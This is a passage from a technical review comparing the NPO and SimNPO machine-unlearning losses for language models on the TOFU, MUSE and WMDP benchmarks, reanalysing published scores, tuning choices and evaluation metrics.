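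A direct test would be to train models with each of the four losses in the grid, on both standard Forget05 and the version where the model had memorized only half of the answers. Each loss would need its own search over β and λ. *SimPO* warns that poor tuning may have weakened the baselines in earlier work on preference training. The search for λ would also have to allow for the smaller forget loss that averaging produces. It would help to add a fifth loss that divides NPO by the same number for every example, the average answer length. This would shift the balance towards the retain set as SimNPO does, without making short and long answers count equally.

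On standard Forget05, length-normalized NPO should perform about as well as SimNPO because their weights are nearly the same. On the half-memorized set, it should fail on the memorized half, as NPO did, because it would start with the same smoothing factor for every answer and the held-out answers would keep their much larger gradients. If it succeeded there, averaging or the retain balance would explain SimNPO's success on that task, and the case against the reference model would lose its strongest evidence.

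## Results on fictitious authors

Fan and colleagues ran NPO and SimNPO on the full Forget05 and Forget10 tasks with Llama-2-7B-chat. SimNPO had higher forget quality and higher utility on both. The table also gives the gap from the retrained model that corresponds to each forget quality. Its last two columns are components of the utility score. The first is the overlap (ROUGE-L) between the model's answers about the retained authors and the true answers, and the second is the average token probability of the true answers.

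| Task | Method | Forget quality | Gap (questions) | Utility | Overlap, retained authors | Probability, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Before unlearning | 0.00 | – | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Forget05 | NPO | 0.79 | 13 of 200 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| | SimNPO | 0.99 | 9 of 200 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Forget10 | NPO | 0.29 | 28 of 400 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| | SimNPO | 0.45 | 24 of 400 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

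On Forget10, the difference between 0.29 and 0.45 comes to about four questions in 400. As a share of the questions, that is half the difference on Forget05. Neither score is near failure, since forget quality drops below 0.05 only when the gap reaches 39 questions. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and training the model to reply "I don't know" all scored below 0.01 on both tasks.

Chance alone would produce gaps of about this size. If two lists of truth ratios were independent samples from one distribution, *D* would average $0.87/\sqrt{n/2}$, or about 17 questions in 200 and 25 in 400. On Forget05, both methods came closer to the retrained model than that, which is possible because the unlearned and retrained models answer the same questions, so their lists are not independent. Forget quality can detect a model that differs clearly from the retrained one, but it is a poor way to rank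 two models that both pass.

### Utility and the retained authors

The larger difference in the table is in utility on Forget10, where SimNPO matches the original model's 0.62 and NPO falls to 0.55. But SimNPO also reduced the overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the true answers from 0.98 to 0.54, so its utility score does not mean that the model kept what it knew.

The score stayed level because other components rose. On questions about real authors, SimNPO's truth-ratio component rose from 0.58 to 0.70 and its probability component from 0.44 to 0.54. Most of the scores on world facts rose as well. If the six components for real authors and world facts had stayed at their original values, SimNPO's utility would be about 0.58 and NPO's about 0.52. SimNPO would still lead by a similar margin, but both methods would show lower utility than the original model.

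On Forget05 the same calculation gives about 0.55 for SimNPO and 0.54 for NPO. With either method, the model lost roughly half its overlap with the answers about the 190 authors in the retain set.

### Forget answers below the retrained level

The SimNPO paper's table also has columns for overlap and probability on the forget set, both labelled as one minus the score. These labels cannot be right for every row, because gradient ascent has 0.00 in both columns, which would mean that a model with zero utility still recited every forget answer with certainty. The rows make sense if the original and retrained models' values are one minus the score, as labelled, and the unlearned models' values are raw scores. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, reprint nearly the same Forget05 figures with the unlearned rows flipped, which supports this reading. Because the figures are reprinted, their table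 is not an independent replication. The figures below are all converted to raw scores.

| Model | Overlap, Forget05 | Probability, Forget05 | Overlap, Forget10 | Probability, Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Both methods made the forget answers less likely than the retrained model did. On Forget05, the answers' average token probability was a fifth of the retrained model's under SimNPO and two fifths under NPO. Such over-forgetting can reveal which answers were in the forget set, as with a positive PrivLeak score on MUSE.

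Forget quality can miss this because the truth ratio doesn't change if unlearning makes right and wrong answers less probable by the same factor.

These figures do not fit well with the argument that NPO overshoots because of its reference model, since SimNPO overshot further on average on Forget05. SimNPO's smoothing factor is already close to zero at the retrained level, so most of the remaining fall probably came from updates meant for other answers, which change the same parameters. The averages could also hide uneven forgetting. NPO's average would be 0.06 if every answer were at 0.06, or if 12 of the 200 were still near 1 and the rest near zero. The second case would fit the claim that NPO misses hard examples, but the mean is the same in both.

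### Training length and sample outputs

Fan and colleagues say they trained NPO for longer on Forget05, up to 20 epochs against SimNPO's 10, to get the best-performing model, but they don't say which score they used to judge performance. For MUSE, they say they measured performance after every epoch and kept the best checkpoint, but they give no such rule for SimNPO on TOFU. On Forget10 they trained both methods for 10 epochs, so training length can't explain SimNPO's lead there, although the ranges searched for the retain weight still differed.

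The paper also prints answers to seven forget questions. Five of NPO's seven answers contain stray German words, such as "Hinweis" (note) and "Unterscheidung" (distinction), and some of the seven are repetitive. When asked to name an author born in Beijing, the retrained model gives the invented name "Zhen Xu", the SimNPO model gives "Jordan Riley Stone", and the NPO model repeats that the name is not disclosed. SimNPO's fluent but incorrect answers read more like the retrained model's than NPO's do.

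Fan and colleagues count two of NPO's answers as failures to unlearn, but both are doubtful. One question is whether an author is working on a new book. The dataset's correct answer is that no public information exists, and NPO's answer is much the same. A model that has drifted towards vague denials would match such an answer without retaining any knowledge of the author.

Both models answer a question about an author's writing style by repeating the word "running". The paper also lists this as a failure to unlearn, but the output contains nothing about the author and is better evidence of damage to the model. Seven selected examples cannot establish how often either method fails this way.

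### A small Llama 3 model and 48 SimNPO settings

Batorski and Swoboda used a 4-billion-parameter language model to write new unlearning losses. They trained a model with each loss, scored it, and had the language model revise the best losses. They also ran NPO and SimNPO on Forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They evaluated all models with OpenUnlearning, a shared code base for unlearning methods and metrics.

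They also trained SimNPO with a grid of 48 combinations of settings. Their main SimNPO result matches one of these runs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and five epochs, in every comparable figure. The next table compares that run with two others from the grid. They report no similar grid for NPO.

| Model | Overlap, forget set | Probability, forget set | Overlap, retained authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
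| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO, main result | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO, same settings, 10 epochs | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, 10 epochs | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| EvoMU's loss for Forget10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In the main result, SimNPO suppressed the forget answers more than NPO but had slightly lower utility, which reverses the order Fan and colleagues found. Five more epochs of training restored their order. With the lower learning rate, SimNPO came close to the retrained model on all four measures and beat NPO on everything except extraction strength, which was slightly higher (0.10 against 0.09). However, that run was chosen as the best of 48 after the results were known, and a search of the same size might have found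 a much better NPO run.

Across the grid, the average probability of the forget answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.85, while utility stayed between 0.55 and 0.60. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which Fan and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B, SimNPO never got the probability below 0.37. Batorski and Swoboda used a different set-up, training only LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) and leaving the original weights fixed. Someone who copied the published learning rate into this set-up would conclude that SimNPO hardly works.

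The grid also offers evidence on which loss the weight of 0.125 multiplies in released SimNPO models, which is in doubt. Batorski and Swoboda describe the setting *d* as a switch for the retain loss and *g* as the weight on that loss, but their results fit neither description. Doubling *g* lowered the probability of the forget answers in all 24 pairs of runs that differed only in *g*, including the 12 pairs in which the retain loss was supposedly off. The results make sense if *g* multiplies the forget loss and *d* is SimNPO's margin γ. The "g0.125" in the open-unlearning project's model name would then also be a weight on the forget loss.

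If *d* is the margin, the results of this grid conflict with the finding that γ = 0 works best. At β = 3.5, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, *g* = 0.25 and 10 epochs, raising *d* from 0 to 1 cut the probability of the forget answers from 0.44 to 0.09 and left utility at 0.59. A margin of 1 lowers SimNPO's constant reference from 1 to 0.75, so the weights shrink later. That may help when the forget loss has a small weight and would otherwise fade too soon. The best margin seems to depend on the other settings.

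### Losses written by a language model

The loss that the *EvoMU* search found for Forget05 is relevant to the case against the reference model. In terms of average token probabilities on forget (*f*) and retain (*r*) examples, it is

$$1.2\left(\log q_f-\log q_{\text{ref},f}\right)+\left(\log q_{\text{ref},r}-\log q_r\right)$$

The loss that Batorski and Swoboda describe as anchored to the reference model has two reference terms, but neither depends on the weights being trained, so they don't affect the gradient. The remaining terms are gradient difference with averaging over tokens, which is SimNPO at β = 0 with a retain weight of about 0.83.

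With Llama-2-7B-chat and seven epochs of training, this loss gave a utility of 0.65 and an overlap of 0.90 on the retained authors. SimNPO's published figures are 0.58 and 0.54. Severe forgetting of retained authors is therefore avoidable, even with a forget loss whose weights never shrink. The adapters, the learning rate and the balance between the forget and retain losses may also have contributed to the difference. Training length mattered too, since the best loss kept an overlap of only 0.66 when Batorski and Swoboda repeated the search with 10 epochs for every candidate.

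The search rewarded low overlap and low probability on the forget set rather than similarity to a retrained model, so the winning model has an average probability of 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the retrained one. Batorski and Swoboda do not report forget quality. By their measures, plain gradient difference also forgets more than SimNPO on Forget05, with a utility only 0.02 lower, yet it fails badly on forget quality. The choice of method would therefore depend on whether a researcher wants to remove the answers or make the model behave as though it had never seen them.

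For Forget10, the search found a loss that does depend on the reference. Its forget term is $q/q_{\text{ref}}$, so its smoothing factor is also $q/q_{\text{ref}}$. The loss resembles length-normalized NPO at β = 1. It suppressed the forget answers almost completely at a utility of 0.58. The retain term is also new, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, but it gives no sign that a reference is harmful on this task.

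### Larger Llama 3 models

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They tuned each method's own settings and the weight of its forget loss, then trained for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The task is Forget10, since they describe 40 examples as 10% of the forget set and their *p*-values match whole numbers of questions out of 400.

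| Model | Method | Forget quality | Gap (questions) | Probability, forget set | Utility | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | NPO | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 81 of 400 | 0.31 | 0.67 | −70 |
| | SimNPO | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 72 of 400 | 0.11 | 0.67 | −49 |
| 3B | NPO | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 90 of 400 | 0.36 | 0.62 | −75 |
| | SimNPO | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 88 of 400 | 0.12 | 0.61 | −62 |

SimNPO has better forget quality on both models, by nine questions on the larger one and two on the smaller, and utility is about equal. But neither method passes, and their gaps are around three times as wide as in the SimNPO paper. The negative PrivLeak scores also suggest under-forgetting, whereas the Llama-2 models in the SimNPO paper had forgotten too much, as measured by average probability.

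One likely cause is the small number of updates. Tang and Khanna used an effective batch size of 128, so an epoch over 400 questions has only three or four updates, and the whole run has 30 to 40. When they later trained the 3B model for 15 epochs, starting from public checkpoints, both methods improved.

They measured that improvement with a combined score. For each measure of forgetting, they calculated how far the model had moved from its starting value towards the retrained model's, and counted anything beyond the retrained value as complete. They then took the harmonic mean of overall forgetting and utility. Over-forgetting therefore doesn't lower the score unless it also lowers utility. After 10 epochs, SimNPO scored 0.688 and NPO 0.648. After 15, the scores were 0.734 and 0.654. The five extra epochs raised SimNPO's score by 0.046, slightly more than the original difference between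 the methods, and NPO's by only 0.006.

Their own method adds a term that pushes the model's internal representations of forget examples away from those of retained ones. Adding this term to SimNPO reduced the gap from 72 questions to 52 on the 8B model and from 88 to 50 on the 3B model. Adding it to gradient difference reduced the gap from 102 questions to 23 on the 3B model, but on the 8B model the gap went from 95 to 97. A change unrelated to the reference model thus made more difference than replacing NPO with SimNPO, though not reliably.

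Tang and Khanna also got the opposite result to Fan and colleagues on relearning. They fine-tuned each unlearned 3B model on 40 forget questions for 64 steps and tracked the probability of the forget answers. The SimNPO model recovered 53% of the lost probability within 32 steps, while the NPO model hardly recovered any. Fan and colleagues had found SimNPO more resistant to relearning, but they measured forget quality instead. The NPO model in Tang and Khanna's test had also forgotten less to begin with, and its resistance is useful only if the model can first be made to forget properly.

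### The cost of tuning

An unlearning run's training loss is a poor guide to which settings work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, varied the random seed and learning rate on Forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B and compared the loss with the model's performance on test questions. The loss kept falling while performance first improved and then got worse. They therefore judge a model by its test scores, using a deviation score for which lower is better:

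$$100\sqrt{m_{\text{forget}}^2+(1-m_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

Here *m* is a measure such as overlap. The score treats zero overlap on the forget set as ideal, though the retrained model does not reach zero. On the 1B results from *EvoMU*, NPO scores 52, the main SimNPO result scores 56, and the SimNPO run with the lower learning rate scores 42. The retrained model also scores 42, and EvoMU's loss scores 40. A method can therefore score better than the retrained model, which unlearning is meant to imitate.

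In Yang and colleagues' motivating example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to another model or dataset took another six. They propose to avoid some of these runs by averaging the weights of already trained models, since the best model often lies between two of them.

NPO's runs also take longer. On four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues measured 20 to 37 minutes for one NPO run and 10 to 24 minutes for one gradient difference run, a ratio of 1.6 to 2.0. They did not time SimNPO, but it needs no more passes through a model than gradient difference. A developer could therefore try up to twice as many settings with SimNPO as with NPO in the same computing time, unless the developer stores the log-probabilities of NPO's reference model in advance. Because results vary this much between settings, the extra runs could matter more than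 the difference between the two losses.

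## Results on books and news

On TOFU, most of the difference between NPO's weights and SimNPO's comes from answer length. MUSE largely removes this difference because its forget sets are long texts that the training code splits into equal chunks. Lee and colleagues timed their unlearning methods on batches of 32 2,048-token inputs and used the same batch size in their unlearning runs. At that chunk length, the 0.8 million tokens of News fill about 390 chunks and the 1.1 million tokens of Books about 540, so an epoch is about 12 updates on News and 17 on Books.

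### What equal chunks leave of SimNPO

If every chunk has 2,048 tokens, length normalization divides β by 2,048 and shrinks the forget gradient by the same factor for every chunk. A researcher could get both effects from a summed loss by choosing a smaller β and a larger retain weight λ. Length normalization makes those settings easier to find, but it can't shift unlearning effort from one passage to another. If SimNPO beats NPO on MUSE, the gain must come from its fixed reference level, the retain weight or other tuning.

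SimNPO's fixed reference level should matter little on Books. The original model reproduces the novels almost word for word, so its average token probability for them is probably close to 1, which is also SimNPO's reference level when γ = 0. The next table assumes an original probability of 0.99 per token and shows how the weight on a 2,048-token chunk changes as that probability falls, before any division by length. It uses β = 0.7, the value Featherless lists for the released MUSE models.

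| Loss | β | Weight at 0.99 | Weight at 0.50 | Weight at 0.15 | Weight at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, summed | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO, averaged | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| NPO, averaged | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| SimNPO | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The last two rows are almost identical. On memorized chunks of equal length, SimNPO is practically the same loss as averaged NPO with the same β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.7 changes the weights far more than removing the reference model does.

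On News the reference model could matter more, because the original model has memorized the articles less completely and probably knows some better than others. But Featherless lists a γ of 3 for the released News model, and at that value SimNPO's weight hardly shrinks during unlearning. If that setting produced the published scores, SimNPO had no useful stopping point on News.

Much of the contrast between easy and hard material in long texts lies within a single chunk. A news report has names and figures that a model could learn only from that report, surrounded by words that any model could predict. Both losses give all 2,048 tokens the same weight, so neither can distinguish the names and figures from the words around them. The token-wise losses in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* could do so in principle.

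### News

Fan and colleagues reran NPO with the benchmark's settings and compared it with SimNPO. The table shows their scores alongside Lee and colleagues' scores for NPO with two retain losses. One is the ordinary training loss, and the other is a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's.

| News | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
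|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| NPO (Fan and colleagues) | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| NPO (Lee and colleagues) | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL retain loss (Lee and colleagues) | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| SimNPO (Fan and colleagues) | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

SimNPO removed more knowledge of the forgotten articles than NPO did. The retrained model scores 29.6 points lower than the original on questions about them. In Fan and colleagues' runs, NPO lowered the score by 6.0 points and SimNPO by 18.1. Lee and colleagues resampled the test questions and got a 95% confidence interval of 47.5 to 61.5 for their own NPO score. SimNPO's score of 44.8 is below that interval, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. The interval does not account for variation between training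 runs.

The difference in retained knowledge is much weaker. SimNPO leads by 2.1 points in Fan and colleagues' comparison, but the two NPO runs differ by 2.9 points, and the better one scores higher than SimNPO.

Both methods target the forget set poorly. SimNPO lowered the score on forgotten articles by 29% and the score on retained articles by 27%. NPO lowered the score on retained articles more than the score on forgotten ones, by 31% compared with 10%. Retraining lowered the score on forgotten articles by 47% and the score on retained articles by 1%.

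Both methods also reduced recitation far below the level of the retrained model, which scores 20.8 on VerbMem because a fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one. A score near 2 means the continuations share almost no words with the real text, which suggests that the model no longer writes normal news prose when given the opening of a forgotten article.

SimNPO also does better than NPO on PrivLeak, scoring 72.9 against NPO's 108.9, but someone with access to token probabilities could still identify many of the forgotten articles. With a retrained AUC of 0.47, these scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.81 for SimNPO and 0.98 for NPO. Given one forgotten article and one that the model never saw, the test would rate the forgotten one as less probable 81% of the time after SimNPO and 98% of the time after NPO.

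PrivLeak is based on Min-K% Prob, a test that uses only the least probable tokens in a text. Both losses also push hardest on these tokens, which may be why an article can score as so unlikely on the test while the model still answers questions about it.

### Books

| Books | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.6 | 58.3 | −56.3 | 67.0 |
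| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| NPO (Fan and colleagues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −31.2 (inferred) | 23.7 |
| NPO (Lee and colleagues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO with KL retain loss (Lee and colleagues) | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| SimNPO (Fan and colleagues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.8 | 48.3 |

SimNPO preserved twice as much of the knowledge meant to be kept as NPO did with the ordinary retain loss. The 95% interval for Lee and colleagues' NPO score runs from 16.1 to 30.1, far below SimNPO's 48.3. But SimNPO lost more than a quarter of the original model's knowledge of the fan wiki.

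The utility questions come from wiki pages that are not used in the retain loss. For that loss, Lee and colleagues set aside 0.2 million tokens of other wiki text, less than a fifth of the length of the novels. A good score therefore means that the retain loss also preserved knowledge from related pages.

Fan and colleagues treat lower VerbMem and KnowMem as better, and by that standard both methods are perfect on Books, with scores of exactly zero. But both erased too much compared with the retrained model, which answers some questions about the novels, probably because the wiki covers the same characters and events. Even a model that lacked the facts would share a few words with the right answers by guessing, so the zeros suggest that neither unlearned model gives normal answers to questions about the novels.

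Fan and colleagues report SimNPO's PrivLeak as −31.17 in the text and −19.82 in the table. The figure in the text is probably NPO's, because it appears in a sentence that compares the two methods and is close to the −30.8 that Lee and colleagues measured for NPO with the same settings. The tables in this report therefore use −19.8 for SimNPO.

Even the better figure is hard to count as a success. Gradient ascent and NPO without retain loss scored −25.0 and −24.3 on Books, although both left a model that scored zero on every other measure. Who's Harry Potter, another method in the benchmark, scored +56.5, and since an AUC cannot exceed 1, this means the retrained model's AUC is at most 0.64. If it is close to that limit, a test that cannot separate the two groups of texts at all (an AUC of 0.5) gives a PrivLeak of about −22.

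SimNPO's score may therefore mean only that the test could no longer separate the forgotten passages from the unseen ones. The unseen passages also come from the Harry Potter books, so a model that assigns equally low probability to all prose of this kind would get such a score. PrivLeak cannot distinguish that outcome from precise forgetting.

### The NPO baseline

Lee and colleagues give the standard NPO formula, which uses the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole text. But the benchmark's code differs from that formula, and the difference has carried over into code for SimNPO. The MUSE scores are therefore not a direct comparison of the two losses as their papers define them.

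The scores make it unlikely that the log-ratio was summed over tokens. With a sum and β = 0.1, the weight on a 2,048-token chunk would fall to one half once each token had lost about half a percent of its probability, so unlearning should have stopped almost at once and left the text well memorized. Yet NPO without a retain loss ruined the model within one epoch, as gradient ascent did. The optimizer's momentum might carry a run past the point where the weights vanish, but NPO with a retain loss ran for ten epochs on News and still ended with scores on the articles far below the retrained model's.

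An average over tokens, or a token-by-token comparison of raw scores, fits these results better. With an average at β = 0.1, each token would have to lose 11 nats before the weight fell to one half, so NPO would be close to gradient ascent throughout. If NPO used raw scores, it would still differ from gradient ascent, because the gradients of raw scores do not shrink for memorized tokens. That might explain why the two methods behave differently with a retain loss. On News, gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss scored 31.0 on knowledge of the forget set, while NPO scored 54.6.

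If the baseline averages over tokens, it already includes one of SimNPO's two changes. The Books comparison would then be between the second and fourth rows of the weight table. SimNPO's weight would shrink much sooner than the baseline's, mainly because its β is larger. That earlier shrinkage could protect retained knowledge even if removing the reference model didn't help.

Fan and colleagues also tuned only SimNPO. They searched β from 0.5 to 1.0 and λ from 0.05 to 0.25 and picked the best of ten epochs, but kept NPO's β at 0.1.

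The benchmark's stopping rule makes this difference larger on Books. Lee and colleagues stop a run at the first epoch after which its retained knowledge is below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if that never happens. On Books the original model already scores below the retrained model, so a run meets this condition before unlearning begins. They therefore used NPO's model after one epoch, or about 17 updates. They did not always apply the rule strictly, since NPO with the KL loss ran for four epochs. Fan and colleagues' NPO scores on Books are so close to theirs that the two runs probably stopped at the same point.

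More training could well have helped NPO here. After one epoch it had already erased everything the forget measures can detect, so with further epochs the retain loss might have restored what the model knew about the wiki. In the *EvoMU* experiments, five additional epochs raised SimNPO's utility on TOFU in this way.

Training time was not a major obstacle to tuning NPO. Lee and colleagues measured 7.59 seconds per update for NPO with the ordinary retain loss on eight A40 GPUs. At that speed, ten epochs on News would take about 15 minutes, plus evaluation time. Gradient ascent with the same retain loss took 6.05 seconds per update. SimNPO should take about as long as gradient ascent, so removing the reference model would save roughly a fifth of the training time on these texts.

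### The retain loss and its weight

Lee and colleagues mention no multiplier on the retain loss, which suggests a weight of 1. If SimNPO's λ of 0.05 to 0.25 multiplies its retain loss, as in Fan and colleagues' formula, SimNPO preserved twice as much knowledge on Books as the baseline did with a much lower retain weight, which would be a strong result for its forget loss. If λ instead multiplies the forget loss, as the TOFU runs for *EvoMU* suggest it does in released code, the retain loss had 4 to 20 times the weight of the forget loss, and SimNPO's advantage in utility would be unsurprising.

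On Books, changing NPO's retain loss to KL raised retained knowledge from 22.8 to 44.6, nearly as large a gain as SimNPO's. The 95% interval for the KL version, 36.5 to 52.8, includes SimNPO's score of 48.3. The KL version also came much closer than SimNPO to the retrained model on VerbMem (17.0, compared with a target of 14.3) and KnowMem (25.0, compared with 28.9). SimNPO was closer on PrivLeak, which can hide excessive forgetting on this corpus, and slightly closer on retained knowledge, where the retrained model scores 74.5. Overall, NPO with the KL loss was still closer to the retrained model on Books.

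On News, the same KL version of NPO kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than SimNPO did, and it came closer to the retrained model on VerbMem. SimNPO removed more knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget. Their PrivLeak scores show opposite errors. NPO left the articles almost as recognizable as before unlearning, while SimNPO made them unusually improbable.

SimNPO could also use the KL loss, but it would need a copy of the original model to compute the target predictions on retained text. A developer could store those predictions in advance, but a full set of probabilities for every token takes far more space than the one number per forget example that NPO needs. Some of what SimNPO saves by dropping the reference model therefore depends on using a simpler retain loss.

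### Several requests in a row

People ask for erasure at different times. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people whose requests arrive 31 days apart. The GDPR gives a developer 30 days to fulfil each request, so the developer must finish the first before the second arrives, then unlearn again from the updated model.

They tested this by splitting an extended News forget set of 3.3 million tokens into four parts of about 0.8 million and applying each method to one part after another. Retained knowledge tended to fall with each part. It also fell when they unlearned larger forget sets in one go, and was lowest at the full 3.3 million tokens. Some of that decline may come from longer training, because a larger forget set means more updates per epoch, about 50 at this size compared with 12.

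Fan and colleagues repeated the sequential test with NPO and SimNPO and measured knowledge of both the forget and the retain sets. They report that SimNPO consistently did better than NPO as the number of requests grew. This extends their result from a single request, but the same uncertainty about tuning applies. After one request, the two methods' retained knowledge also differed by only 2.1 points.

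In this test, the choice of reference could matter even when all chunks have the same length. Lee and colleagues found that NPO also made retained and unseen articles less probable, though it affected the forgotten ones most. Articles in the second request may therefore start out less probable than they were under the original model. If NPO takes a new frozen copy of the model as its reference at the start of each request, every article's weight returns to 1 despite the earlier drop in probability. The reference also changes with each request, so it doesn't limit the total drift from the original model.

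SimNPO's constant does not change between requests. If earlier requests have lowered an article's average token probability to 0.30 before its own unlearning request, SimNPO with β = 0.7 and γ = 0 would start with a weight of 0.60 before division by length. It would therefore update the model less on an article that had already lost probability. With the γ of 3 listed for the released News model, the starting weight would be 1.79 and this protection would largely disappear.

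## Results on hazardous knowledge and other facts learned in pretraining

The hazardous knowledge in WMDP comes from pretraining, so the forget set can only stand in for the documents the model learned it from. The forget set consists of scientific text on related subjects, which the model may or may not have seen. The test uses multiple-choice questions, so unlearning succeeds only if lowering the probability of the scientific text also removes the model's ability to pick the right answer.

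Without a retrained model, researchers don't know how probable each passage should be after unlearning. They therefore can't tell which examples are hard, or check directly whether NPO lowers the probability of some passages too much and others too little.

The target is chance-level accuracy, 25%, but a model retrained without the hazardous papers would not score that low, because it could still use general biology to rule out some wrong answers. Once accuracy reaches 25%, further unlearning doesn't change the score, so two models at 25% may have lost very different amounts of knowledge. Excess unlearning shows up only as lost utility, and only if the utility test covers the affected subjects.

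### Biosecurity questions on Zephyr-7B

Fan and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP and the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and unrelated text as the retain set. They compared NPO and SimNPO with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the WMDP benchmark's recommended method. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of text in the forget set towards a fixed random vector, and keeps its representations of retained text close to the original model's. The table shows accuracy, calculated from their forgetting scores (one minus accuracy).

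| Zephyr-7B-beta | Accuracy on WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65 | 59 |
| RMU | 32 | 57 |
| NPO | 26 | 44 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 48 |

NPO and SimNPO both reduced the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions to about chance, but SimNPO retained four more points on MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error on each score is only about 0.4 points, too small to explain the difference. Variation between training runs might explain it, but the published scores don't include any measure of that variation.

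NPO and SimNPO both lowered the model's MMLU score substantially. Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, and the original model scored 34 points above that. NPO lost 15 of those points and SimNPO lost 11, while RMU lost 2. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both NPO and SimNPO unlearn by making the model diverge from its original state, which inevitably reduces utility to some extent, and that the loss is especially clear on WMDP.

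The SimNPO paper attributes RMU's better utility to the fact that RMU changes only layers 5, 6 and 7, while NPO and SimNPO change the whole model. Restricting SimNPO to the same three layers would test this explanation. RMU also differs in using the original model as a target on retained text, and it stopped at 32% accuracy. Lowering accuracy the last few points to chance may reduce utility the most.

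### The shared search range

On WMDP, Fan and colleagues ran both NPO and SimNPO for 125 steps and searched learning rates from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.05 to 7.5. They found no public NPO code for WMDP, so they adapted the TOFU code.

The same range of β is not equivalent for NPO and SimNPO, because only SimNPO averages over tokens. If the adapted code follows NPO's published formula, a SimNPO β of 7.5 on a 500-token passage corresponds to an NPO β of 0.015, which is below the range searched. For any passage longer than 150 tokens, the weight is more sensitive to a fall in average token probability with the smallest NPO β in the range than with the largest SimNPO β.

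Using the same retain weight of 5 also makes the comparison uneven, because SimNPO's forget loss is smaller. SimNPO's four-point advantage could come from the resulting difference in the balance between forgetting and retaining, and so could its advantage on TOFU.

### The same benchmark on Llama 3

Batorski and Swoboda followed Fan and colleagues' evaluation protocol with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared standard methods with two losses from their automated search, one found on WMDP and one on TOFU's Forget05 task. They applied the TOFU loss here unchanged.

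| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Accuracy on WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 73 | 65 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 26 |
| NPO | 27 | 51 |
| SimNPO | 25 | 44 |
| Loss found on WMDP | 25 | 53 |
| Loss found on Forget05 | 33 | 62 |

NPO and SimNPO again score near chance on the hazardous questions, but this time NPO scores seven points higher on MMLU. Batorski and Swoboda still call SimNPO the best baseline, presumably because its forgetting score is higher (0.75 compared with 0.73). That difference matters little when both models are close to guessing, so a developer would probably prefer the NPO model.

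Which method ranks higher therefore depends on the model or the settings. SimNPO lost about a third of the original model's above-chance MMLU score on Zephyr and about half on Llama 3, while NPO lost 44% on Zephyr and 35% on Llama 3. Shkabrii and colleagues' warning about rankings from a single checkpoint also applies here, because stopping a run slightly earlier can leave the model with more hazardous knowledge and much better utility.

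The loss found on Forget05, which amounts to SimNPO at β = 0, is the most informative comparison for SimNPO. Its gradient weights never shrink, yet it lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3 points while lowering accuracy on hazardous knowledge by 40. That trade-off is similar to RMU's on Zephyr, but this loss doesn't intervene on internal representations as RMU does.

Plain gradient difference, whose weights don't shrink either, reduced MMLU to chance. Shrinking weights are therefore neither necessary for preserving utility nor the main reason these two runs differ. Averaging, the balance between the losses and the length of training are more likely reasons. The Forget05 loss stopped short of chance accuracy, so these results don't show how much utility would remain after complete forgetting.

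### Does SimNPO drift?

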